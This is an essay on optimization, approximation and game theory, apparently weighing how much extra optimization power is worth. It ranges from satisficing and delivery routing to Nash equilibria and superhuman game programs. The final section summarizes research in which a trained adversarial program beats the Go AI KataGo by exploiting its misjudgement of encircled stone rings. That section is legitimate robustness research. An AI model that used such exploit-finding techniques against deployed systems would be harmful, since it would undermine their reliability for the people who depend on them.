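Many economists regard satisficing as a form of optimizing. In their view, people with limited time and information are still maximizing, given all the constraints they face. Waiting might cost the seller who stops at $270,000 more than the example assumes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this view to George Stigler's 1961 work on search.

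Simon knew this argument well, because he had worked out the optimal rule for selling a house in the appendix to his 1955 paper. The seller should accept an offer if it is at least as high as the price they can expect on average by refusing it. But to calculate that price, they need to know the probability of every possible offer in every later period. A seller without this information can still start with a high price, see what offers come in and adjust the price.

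Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, conceded that in the long run an aspiration level that keeps adapting might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs. But he argued that satisficing requires far less knowledge and calculation.

Weighing the benefit of more thought against the effort it takes also creates a regress, because the weighing itself takes thought. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the bettor to know the digit, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that a theory that allowed for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

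The objection is right that one can always find a search cost that makes a person's stopping point optimal. But if the cost is chosen afterwards to fit, the theory doesn't predict when anyone will stop. Experiments can test Simon's account more directly. In a 2011 experiment described by Artinger and colleagues, Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin had people choose among options whose values took some arithmetic to work out, and recorded which option they preferred at each moment. The participants moved from worse options to better ones and stopped once they found one above a certain level. Other experiments found that people can learn to stop near the optimal point with enough practice.

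Simon's reply is especially strong for hard problems of design and strategy, where nobody knows how good the unexplored options are. A planner can still use optimization as a tool. Simon pointed out that one can find either a satisfactory solution to a realistic model or the optimal solution to a simplified one. He and three colleagues had taken the second approach for factories with fluctuating orders. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best production plan easy to calculate, but the plan was optimal only for a factory with such costs.

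Lowering the standard does not always make a problem easy. "Find a route under 500 km" is trivial if the shortest route is 100 km but may be very hard if it is 499 km. A fast method that could meet every achievable standard, and report when a standard was impossible, could also find the optimum. If all routes have whole-number lengths up to a million kilometers, the method could find the shortest length in 20 checks by testing whether a route exists below 500,000 km, then below 250,000 or 750,000, and so on. Satisficing therefore avoids intractability only when the standard is loose enough. Even finding an exam timetable without clashes is NP-hard.

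### How far random search gets

The simplest search is to draw options at random and keep the best. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss the top 5% is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of at least one option in the top 5%. Reaching the top 1% with the same confidence takes 299 draws. These numbers don't depend on how many options there are or how their quality is distributed.

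However, an option in the top 5% may still be far worse than the best. For 10,000 random addresses in a square kilometer, the shortest tour is about 71 km long. A tour in random order is about 5,200 km long on average, and any tour shorter than about 5,180 km is in the top 5%. Even the best of a million random tours would be about 5,100 km long, about seventy times the optimum. Always driving to the nearest unvisited address typically gives a tour only about 25% longer than the optimum.

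How fast quality improves depends on its distribution. If it follows the normal distribution, or bell curve, the expected best result rises slowly:

| Random draws | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 |

Suppose the values of designs are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 designs is then worth about 125 on average, and the best of a million about 149, so examining 10,000 times as many designs yields 19% more value. A satisficer who accepts the first design at least two standard deviations above the mean examines 44 designs on average. That number rises to 741 for a threshold of three standard deviations, about 32,000 for four and about 3.5 million for five.

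These figures assume that the draws are independent and that the searcher can tell which is best. Designs by people who trained together tend to resemble one another. If the correlation between any two designs is 0.75, the best of 100 is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.5. Unreliable tests also reduce the gain. If the test's errors vary as much as the designs do, the design with the highest score is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean.

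With a heavy-tailed distribution, a few options are far better than the rest. Suppose every option is worth at least 1, and the share worth more than *x* is 1/*x*². The best of 100 draws is then worth about 18 on average, and the best of a million about 1,770, so ten thousand times as many draws yield about a hundred times the value. If values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 draws already averages 0.99.

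Guided search can do far better than random search. If a design has 100 yes-or-no decisions, each worth one point if right, random designs score 50 on average. The best of 100 scores about 62 and the best of a million about 74, while the chance that a single draw scores 100 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. But someone who changes one decision at a time and keeps each change that raises the score reaches 100 after at most 100 changes. This works because the decisions don't affect each other. When they do, the search can get stuck, as local search for a tour can.

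The slow growth in the table therefore supports premise 3 (that powerful agents get only slightly better solutions) only if agents search blindly among options with thin-tailed quality. But more intelligent agents presumably differ from less intelligent ones mainly in how well they guide their search.

### Smooth, threshold and rank payoffs

How much a better solution is worth depends on the type of payoff. With a *smooth* payoff, value changes gradually with quality. For example, a delivery route that is 1% shorter saves about 1% of the fuel. With a *threshold* payoff, a solution has full value if it meets a standard and none if it doesn't. With a *rank* payoff, only the best of the competing solutions earns anything.

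One project can involve all three. A bridge must carry its load, which is a threshold. The less steel it uses, the more money the builder saves, which is a smooth payoff. If the contract goes to the lowest bidder, the second-lowest bid earns nothing, however close it was.

Approximation ratios and optimality gaps are most informative when payoffs are smooth. When a solution has to meet a threshold, it can be far from optimal and fully adequate, or very close to optimal and useless. Suppose the lightest bridge of a certain type that can carry a 40-tonne truck contains 50 tonnes of steel. A design that uses 100 tonnes has an optimality gap of 100% but can carry the truck. One that uses 49.5 tonnes is within 1% of the optimal weight and fails under the truck. A 128-bit key with one wrong bit is more than 99% correct but opens nothing, and someone who tries it can't tell from the failure how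 close it was.

A much longer search can be justified when the payoff depends on an option's rank. In the *secretary problem*, an employer interviews 100 candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and succeeds only by hiring the very best. The employer should reject the first 37 and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those. This strategy finds the best candidate about 37% of the time. Artinger and colleagues classify it as satisficing, because the employer uses the best of the first 37 as the aspiration level for the rest. They also report that Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller found that other goals, such as maximizing the average quality of the person hired, call for a shorter search.

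### When a tiny error is too large

Chemistry has thresholds that are harder to see. The speed of a reaction depends on the energy barrier that the molecules have to cross. All else being equal, the rate is proportional to

e^(−*E*/*RT*),

where *E* is the height of the barrier, *T* the temperature and *R* the gas constant. At room temperature, *RT* is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). If a chemist underestimates the barrier by 1.4 kcal/mol, the predicted rate is too high by a factor of e^(1.4/0.59), or about ten.

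An error of 1.4 kcal/mol is tiny compared with the energies that chemists calculate to find the barrier. The total energy of a water molecule, relative to its separate electrons and nuclei, is about 48,000 kcal/mol. The *Hartree–Fock method* approximates it by treating each electron as if it moved in the average field of the others. It searches only electron arrangements of a simple form for the one with the lowest energy. For water it recovers about 99.5% of the total. That would be an excellent approximation ratio for a delivery route, but here the missing 0.5% is about 230 kcal/mol.

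Much of that error cancels because the barrier is a difference between two energies that are wrong in similar ways, but the rest can still matter a great deal. B3LYP, for many years the most popular of the faster modern methods, typically underestimates the barriers of hydrogen-atom transfer reactions by about 4 kcal/mol, which makes the predicted rates at room temperature several hundred times too high.

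Whether such an error is acceptable depends on the question. In a flame at 1,000 kelvins, the same 1.4 kcal/mol error changes the calculated rate by only a factor of two. If a chemist wants to know which of two reactions is faster and the method underestimates both barriers equally, the comparison is still correct.

The *local density approximation*, one of the simplest ways to calculate the properties of solids, predicts the spacing of the atoms in silicon to within 1% but gives only about half its band gap. An engineer could rely on it for the structure of a new solar-cell material but not for its efficiency. Rough methods can also be good enough to discard most of a long list of candidate materials, if the engineer then tests the rest in the laboratory.

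### Standards that rivals set

Many standards for what is good enough depend on how well competitors perform, unlike the load a bridge must carry, which stays the same however good other engineers become. Thomas Burke won the Olympic 100 meters in 1896 in 12.0 seconds, while the men's qualifying standard for the 2024 Games was 10.00 seconds.

When the payoff depends on rank, the standard for "good enough" can rise quickly. Suppose ten firms each try 100 random designs from the same distribution, and the firm with the best design wins. Each firm has a 10% chance of winning. If nine of them increase their efforts to 1,000 designs, the tenth firm's chance falls to 100 in 9,100, or about 1.1%, although its design is as good as before. If quality is normally distributed, the best rival design improves only from about 3.2 to 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

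Used-car dealers adjust their standards to the competition much as Simon described. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in a 2016 study of the online market that almost all dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells. Dealers wait less time before each cut where there are more dealers and more people nearby. A dealer with many competitors learns sooner that a price is too high.

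Companies face the same pressure. Simon noted that a firm needs only positive profits to survive, not the largest possible ones. A monopolist can therefore stay in business with plans far from the optimum. But when rivals cut costs and lower prices, a firm whose methods were good enough last year can start to lose money even if it performs as well as before.

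## What small gains in optimization are worth

Premise 4 is that slightly better solutions give only slightly more power. Power is hard to measure, but many organizations have estimated how much money better planning saved them.

A small saving can raise profit substantially when profit is a small share of revenue. If a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 million to $3.97 million, about a third. With costs of $70 million, the same percentage cut would raise profit by only 2.3%. Gwern argues that a shipping company that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage, because such companies keep only a few per cent of revenue as profit. But a plan rarely affects every cost. If route planning influences a fifth of the first company's costs, reducing that fifth by 1% raises profit by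 about 6.5%.

### Delivery routes at UPS

The parcel company UPS developed a program called ORION that sets the order of each driver's 140 to 160 daily stops. It uses local search, including variants of Lin and Kernighan's method. Before ORION, drivers roughly followed a standard route through their area and adjusted it by their own judgment.

Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million. ORION had saved $320 million by the end of 2015. They expected it to save 100 million miles and $300–400 million a year once all 55,000 US drivers were using it. These are UPS's own figures, though they were checked by a group that reported to the chief financial officer and had no stake in the project.

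The figures of 100 million miles and $350 million saved a year are at least consistent with each other. At 250 working days a year, 100 million miles is about 7.3 miles per driver per day. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Jack Levis of UPS values one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, so 7.3 miles would be worth about $364 million. UPS had revenue of $58 billion and a net profit of $4.8 billion in 2015, so a saving of $350 million is 0.6% of revenue and, before tax, equals about 7% of net profit.

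### Scheduling power plants

MISO runs the power grid across much of the central United States. Starting a power plant costs money, and a running plant usually can't go below some minimum output, so choosing which plants to run is an integer program. MISO launched a regional energy market in 2005 and extended it in 2009 to services such as reserve capacity. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, reports estimated savings of $2.1–3.0 billion from 2007 to 2010, based on MISO's own annual study.

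The baseline was a region where each utility concentrated on its own area, so much of the saving probably came from pooling plants. Suppose one utility has 300 megawatts of plants that cost $20 per megawatt-hour to run, its neighbor's plants cost $50, and each needs 200 megawatts. Operating separately, they spend a total of $14,000 an hour. If the first utility runs its plants at full capacity and sends the surplus to its neighbor, they spend $11,000, or 21% less. Neither could have saved this money with a better solver, because each was already using its own plants optimally. According to RTO Insider, MISO claimed to have saved more than $4 billion in 2022 and attributed most of that to the size of its territory.

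PJM, another US grid operator, ran the same day-ahead scheduling problem with its existing software and with integer programming. It found that integer programming would save about $60 million a year, according to FERC (2011), the federal energy regulator. MISO's figures for 2007 to 2010 average $525–750 million a year. The two grids differ too much for an exact comparison, and a large pooled market also needs a good solver, but the change of market seems to have been worth several times more than the change of software.

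### Buying back television channels

In 2016 and 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought broadcasting rights from television stations to free up channels for mobile internet. It offered each station successively lower prices. A station that refused an offer could stay on the air, possibly on a new channel, so before lowering an offer, the FCC had to check that it could still fit that station in without interference.

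Checking whether a station fits into the available channels is an NP-hard problem, and the FCC had to solve it thousands of times in every round. If the solver ran out of time, the FCC had to assume the station would not fit. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the offer to such a station then stayed frozen until the end of the auction. A single timeout could make the FCC overpay for a station or buy one it didn't need.

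Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown describe the custom solver they built for the auction in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (2017). They tested it on simulated-auction problems that a simple greedy method could not solve. It solved 96% of them within a minute, compared with 80% for the best off-the-shelf solver. Fewer than 3% of all problems were this hard, so the custom solver improved on the off-the-shelf one in fewer than one problem in 200.

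Yet Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, estimate from simulations that the off-the-shelf solver could have raised the cost by more than 20%, or about $2 billion on the $10.05 billion the FCC paid stations. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much stations valued their licenses, and it comes from people who helped build the solver and design the auction, though they have published their simulator.

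The rules of the auction mattered as much as the solver. Leyton-Brown and colleagues estimate that leaving out the stations in a second, less valuable band would have raised the cost by 20–30%. The FCC's procedure for deciding how many channels to clear added 4–50%, compared with starting from the right number. They also found a simple procedure that would have avoided most of that increase.

### Award finalists

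INFORMS gives the annual Franz Edelman Award for applied work in operations research. Lustig, Pekgün and Chari (2026), in their *Introduction* to the 2025 finalists' papers, explain that volunteer verifiers question each team, the users of its work and the client's managers. INFORMS (2026) describes the 2026 finalists, including Microsoft, which won. The table gives some of the gains from both years:

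| Organization | What it improved | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| WM (2025) | Routes for industrial waste trucks | 1.24% more efficiency, or $11 million a year |
| Lufthansa Group (2025) | Recovery from flight disruptions | €12 million a year |
| SF Express (2025) | Parcel network in China | over $1 billion since 2018 |
| Amazon (2025) | Division of its US network into regions | $0.45 per item |
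| ECCO (2026) | Restocking of 536 shoe stores | 1.09% of key operating costs, or several million euros a year |
| India's food distribution department (2026) | Transport of food to the public | 2.5 billion rupees a year |
| Microsoft (2026) | Shipments for its data centers | tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year |

Both gains reported as percentages are close to 1%, similar to the 0.7% of computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered for Google. Typical projects probably gain less, because teams enter only their successes and the judges pick the best of those. Some of the benefits may also have other causes. For example, WM's waste division raised its operating margin by 1.57 percentage points, but a 1.24% cut in costs would by itself add less than 1.24 points.

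### Who keeps the savings

Suppose two companies sell the same service for $100 and each spends $97 to provide it. If one cuts its cost by 1%, to $96.03, it could charge $96.50 and still make a small profit, while its rival would lose money at that price. A 1% lead could drive the rival out of business if customers cared only about price, the leader could serve all of them, and the rival never caught up.

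Rivals usually catch up. Once both companies have costs of $96.03, competition will tend to push the price down to about $99.03, where each earns $3 again. Customers then get the saving, and the first company keeps only the extra profit it made in the meantime. A company that doesn't copy the improvement earns $2.03 at the new price, about a third less than before. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

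UPS has made ORION hard to copy exactly by patenting much of the system and keeping the details of the algorithm secret. But it has hosted groups from other companies wanting to learn how it uses methods like ORION's, and Holland and colleagues published their mathematical formulation of the routing problem. Competitors can also build on the same published research or buy routing software.

### The ceiling on a single plan

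If a route plan costs 5% more than the optimum, a better plan can save at most 4.8% of the current cost. This limit is the same for a company of any size, although a larger company saves more dollars from the same percentage.

The possible savings on UPS's routes may have been larger than this. People who plan routes of up to 25 stops by eye come within 5% of the optimum, but a UPS driver has about six times as many stops, some with delivery deadlines. Holland and colleagues quote a member of the deployment team who had seen gains of 15% in stops per mile, which means 13% fewer miles per stop. This is one person's account of good results, but it suggests some drivers' routes were much further than 5% from the optimum.

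Small advantages accumulate, as Gwern expects, if they raise the rate of growth and not only the level of performance. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 59% more money after 50 years. But a company whose routes are 1% cheaper than its rival's still has only a 1% cost advantage after 50 years, unless it can invest the savings at a better return than its rival gets. It also can't keep cutting the cost by 1% a year, because a plan that starts 5% above the minimum cost would reach that minimum in the fifth year.

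Planners can get past this limit by changing what they optimize. In 2023, Amazon split its US delivery network into eight largely self-sufficient regions, which shortened the distance between customers and warehouses by 15%, a reduction that better driving routes from the old warehouses could not have achieved. At a billion items a year, a saving of $0.45 per item is worth $450 million.

Before ORION, UPS computerized its planning and began printing labels that showed workers which van and shelf each package belonged on. By 2011 UPS estimated that this had helped cut its driving by 85 million miles a year, almost as much as it later expected from ORION, even though the new system did not yet optimize routes. ORION originally left another large decision to people. Levis told Esri that a human still decided which vehicle would deliver each package.

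### From a better plan to its use

UPS began developing ORION, its routing algorithm, around 2003, but only 1,697 drivers were using it by 2012. The number reached 20,094 in 2014, and UPS expected all 55,000 drivers to be using it by the end of 2016. At full scale, each year of delay cost UPS $300–400 million, more than the whole project cost.

The first version's routes looked cheaper in laboratory tests, but drivers could not use them. It scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when drivers were supposed to be collecting packages from them. It also ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers had to search for packages. The maps put some customers in the wrong place. After several months of field tests, the team had to stop and was given 12 months to prove the idea could work.

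The team then spent months building routes by hand to learn what made a route practical. It added limits on how far each customer could move from their usual place in the sequence of stops. These limits cannot make the shortest route shorter, but they made the routes usable. In October 2007 the team demonstrated the new version to the vice president of industrial engineering, who asked whether UPS had been rewarding its drivers for doing the wrong thing all these years.

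Preparing the data caused much of the remaining delay. ORION's computers can optimize 30,000 routes a minute, but UPS first estimated that correcting the maps and preparing a single route would take 17 working days. It eventually reduced this to six, which for 55,000 routes comes to about 1,300 years of work, so UPS had 700 people deploying the system full time.

Some drivers still depart from ORION's routes. Holland and colleagues concede that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can beat it. According to Transport Topics, UPS encourages drivers to use their own judgment. Lufthansa's system for handling disruptions has also only partly replaced human decisions. At its subsidiary Swiss, the system automated about a quarter of controllers' schedule changes.

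A more intelligent planner might have foreseen some of the first version's faults, but someone would still have had to find out where the customers' doors were and persuade drivers to change their habits. Putting a plan into practice can take much less time when software carries it out, as in Google's data centers.

### From markets to contests for power

In a market, a company that is slightly worse than its rival usually loses some profit or customers, but in many other contests the loser gets nothing. USA Cycling won the 2025 Edelman Award for work with its women's pursuit team, which had finished sixth at the 2023 world championships. Its analysts used integer programming to help choose the riders, their order and the timing of their turns at the front. At the 2024 Olympics the team won gold, riding about eight seconds, or 3%, faster than the year before. The project also included wind-tunnel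 tests, so optimization explains only part of the improvement.

The more luck such a contest involves, the less often a small lead wins it. Suppose one side performs 1% better on average, and luck makes the difference between the two sides vary according to a normal distribution. The better side wins 84% of the time if the standard deviation is 1%, but only 54% of the time if it is 10%. Wars probably involve more luck than cycling races, so a 1% better plan would rarely decide a war by itself.

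Some of the arithmetic for firms also applies to states. A state that needs 97% of its resources to keep running can use the other 3% against its rivals, and saving 1% of the 97% would increase that 3% by about a third. The same ceiling applies, and poor maps and reluctant people cause the same delays.

Competition limits the gains less reliably in a contest for power than in a market. States copy one another's methods and steal one another's secrets, but they have no customers to pass the savings on to. In most markets, the law restricts what a leading company may do to its rivals, and a company that falls behind can often copy the leader and recover. But the winner of a war may be able to disarm the loser and keep it from recovering, so even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if it was large enough to decide the war.

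## Approximate equilibria and how far near-equilibrium play can be exploited

Unlike the length of a delivery route, the success of a battle plan or poker strategy depends on the opponent, who may study it and change tactics. Such a strategy has no fixed optimum to compare it with, so game theorists measure how much an opponent could gain by adapting to it.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and the loser of each round pays the winner one unit. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. If a player instead picks rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent can exploit this by always playing paper, which wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 units per round.

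A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. In an *approximate Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. If both players play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, they break even, but either could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, so this is an approximate equilibrium with an error of 0.1.

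*Exploitability* applies to a single strategy in a two-player *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It is how much the strategy loses to its best counter-strategy, relative to the *value* of the game, which is the average result when both sides play perfectly. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero, so the 40–30–30 mix has an exploitability of 0.1. Most opponents would win less. One who always plays rock breaks even, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.1 per round.

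### Zero-sum games

A player in a zero-sum game can find the safest strategy with a linear program. Let *r*, *p* and *s* be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, and let *v* be the average result the player wants to guarantee. The strategy must earn at least *v* against each of the opponent's options:

- *p* − *s* ≥ *v* against rock
- *s* − *r* ≥ *v* against paper
- *r* − *p* ≥ *v* against scissors

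The three left-hand sides add up to zero, so *v* can't be more than zero, and it reaches zero only if all three probabilities are equal.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that the most one player can guarantee in such a game equals the least the other can hold them to. If each player solves their own linear program, their strategies therefore form an equilibrium. Each strategy also guarantees its player the same minimum expected payoff against an opponent who plays a different strategy or knows the probabilities in advance.

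Finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is easy if the game is small enough to write down in full, because linear programming can do it in polynomial time. Chess and poker are difficult because they have far too many situations to list.

### Games where both sides can lose

Most real conflicts are not zero-sum, because both sides can end up worse off. In such games, playing one's part in an equilibrium may not protect either player. Suppose two friends want to meet but can't talk beforehand, and each can go to the station or the café. Both going to the station is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the café. If each plays their part in a different equilibrium, they miss each other.

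Equilibria of general games are also hard to find. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one. Because an equilibrium always exists, complexity theorists classify the problem of finding one using a class called PPAD rather than NP. The standard PPAD problem involves a huge network in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, the task is to find the end of some path. There must be one, but following the path step by step may take exponentially long.

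Finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, which means that the problem is in the class PPAD and that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for games with four or more players and others soon extended the proof to three. Chen and Deng then proved it for two. Adding a condition can make the problem harder. According to *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023), it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a particular option.

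### What fast algorithms can guarantee

To compare errors across games, researchers scale the payoffs so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1. On this scale, the error of 0.1 in rock-paper-scissors becomes 0.05.

A simple method by Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees an error of at most 1/2 in any two-player game. It starts with any option A for the first player, finds the second player's best response B to A, and then finds the first player's best response C to B. The second player always plays B, and the first plays A or C with equal probability. The first player already plays C half the time, so switching to C entirely can gain at most 1/2. B is the second player's best response to A, so switching from B can help only when the first player plays C, which is half the time.

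Improving on this has been slow. Tsaknakis and Spirakis reached 0.3393, which stood for 15 years until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, reached 1/3. Both guarantees, like the newest one, allow an arbitrarily small extra error. A preprint by Davit Gondauri then reported an improvement of 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵. After corresponding with him, Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, lowered the guarantee to about 0.30954. They report that OpenAI's Codex proposed and refined the algorithm and developed the proof, using components from Li and Li's earlier work.

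An error of 0.31 is still large, because a player could gain almost a third of the difference between the best and worst outcomes by switching strategies.

Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 how to make the error as small as desired by spending more computing time. Suppose we know an exact equilibrium of a game with *n* options for each player. We draw *k* options at random from the first player's mix and have that player choose evenly among them. For any one option of the second player, the chance that its average payoff changes by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*k*ε²). This bound falls exponentially as *k* grows, so a *k* proportional to ln *n*/ε² is enough to keep the average payoffs of all *n* options within ε of their original values at once. The same argument works for the other player.

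So every game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player chooses evenly from a short list of options, possibly with repeats. An algorithm can find one without knowing the exact equilibrium, by trying every pair of short lists and checking whether either player could gain much by switching. For a fixed error, this takes *quasi-polynomial* time, *n*^O(log *n*), which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. With *n* = 1,000 options each and an error ε of 0.1, the list length ln *n*/ε² is 691, and there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰ pairs of lists to try, so the method is useless in practice.

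The sampling argument still shows that good strategies can be fairly simple. In a zero-sum game where each side has a million options, some even mix of 691 of them guarantees a result within 0.1 of the best possible guarantee.

### The lower bound and its assumption

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some small fixed error, no algorithm can be much faster than this. Any algorithm for that error needs time *n*^((log *n*)^(1−o(1))), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Nobody knows whether polynomial-time algorithms can reach errors between that one and 0.30954.

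His theorem assumes the *Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD*, which concerns the path problem rather than 3-SAT. This hypothesis states that finding the end of a path takes time exponential in *n*, the length of the network's description, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the claimed refutations of the ordinary hypothesis don't directly contradict the PPAD version, because they save less than a factor of log *n* in the exponent.

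If the refutations are correct, a stricter version that doesn't allow for logarithmic factors would be false, because one can write the path problem as a 3-SAT formula whose number of variables is proportional to *n*. So Rubinstein's bound still stands, but it now has less support. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* had already raised the question of how plausible the assumption was for PPAD, even if the ordinary hypothesis held.

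Approximation is harder with more players. Under the same assumption, Deng and colleagues proved that for every fixed error below 1, there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error that small. An error of 1 is trivial, because every set of strategies achieves it.

These theorems have limited relevance to the argument from intractability because they apply to general games, where finding an equilibrium would not make an agent safe, let alone certain to win. An equilibrium strategy does protect a player in two-player zero-sum games, but there the obstacle to finding one is the size of the game.

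### Learning from regret

The most successful early methods for large zero-sum games with hidden information were based on *regret*, the difference between what a player earned and what another option would have earned.

Suppose a program plays rock against paper and loses one unit. Paper would have drawn, so its regret for paper is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret for scissors is 2. In the next round, it plays each option with a probability proportional to the total regret for that option so far, so paper gets 1/3 and scissors 2/3. Options with negative totals get a probability of zero.

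The program's average regret shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If two copies of the program play a zero-sum game against each other, the total exploitability of their average strategies equals the sum of their average regrets. The average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, even though the strategies the copies play from round to round may keep cycling.

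*Counterfactual regret minimization*, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, extends this to games with many moves. In poker, it keeps a separate regret total for each situation a player can distinguish by their own cards and the bets so far. It weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that situation if the player did everything possible to reach it. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is at most the sum of these separate regrets, so a program can limit it by reducing each one separately.

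### Poker

In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used a faster version of this method on heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The calculation covered about 14 trillion situations and ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. The resulting strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, where the big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths per game.

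Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play is too short to detect the remaining error with statistical confidence. Luck makes the result of a single game vary with a standard deviation of about five big blinds. Someone who played 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would complete about 61 million games, and their average result would still have a standard deviation of about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind per game. To be 95% sure that skill and not luck had put them ahead, they would need an average win of about 1.05 thousandths, which is more than even a perfect counter-strategy wins on average.

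In no-limit hold'em, players choose the size of their bets, which raises the number of situations to about 10¹⁶¹. Programs of the early 2010s merged similar hands and bet sizes and solved the resulting smaller game. They played well against ordinary opponents but were highly exploitable. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling tested several leading programs against an opponent that adapted to them using only a simple search. It won more than three big blinds per hand, four times what it would have won if the programs had folded every hand.

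Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus also started from a simplified game, but during play it recalculated the rest of each hand in more detail, using the bets the opponent had actually made. At night it expanded the simplified game to include the bet sizes its opponents had used most. In January 2017 it beat four professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. The professionals spent their evenings comparing notes on its weaknesses but never found a lasting one. This is some evidence that it was hard to exploit, but nobody has measured its exploitability.

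In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average. It won about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, and computing its basic strategy would have cost less than $150 at cloud prices. Pluribus therefore succeeded without that guarantee, and even though equilibria are hard to compute in general games.

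### Stratego and other games with much to hide

The methods behind the poker program Libratus rely on the small number of hands an opponent can hold in Texas hold'em, which is 1,326. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ ways. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a Google DeepMind program that was trained to approximate an equilibrium by playing against itself and reached the level of human experts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on the online platform Gravon.

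Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, then beat the best human player with a program called Ataraxos. It learns by playing against itself, with a penalty that keeps its choices random early in training and weakens later. When the team relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but became predictable and often easy to exploit. During a game, a second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are, and the program plays out each possible move under many such estimates.

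Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and earned extra money for each win or draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, about a five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepNash.

A similar result followed for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four graphics processors. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

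These matches measure how well a program does against particular people, so they give only a lower bound on its exploitability. A better opponent might have found a weakness that these people missed.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far surpassed every human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's neural network to predict its moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

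The adversary leads KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network evaluates such rings very inaccurately. It typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| none (no search) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
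| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

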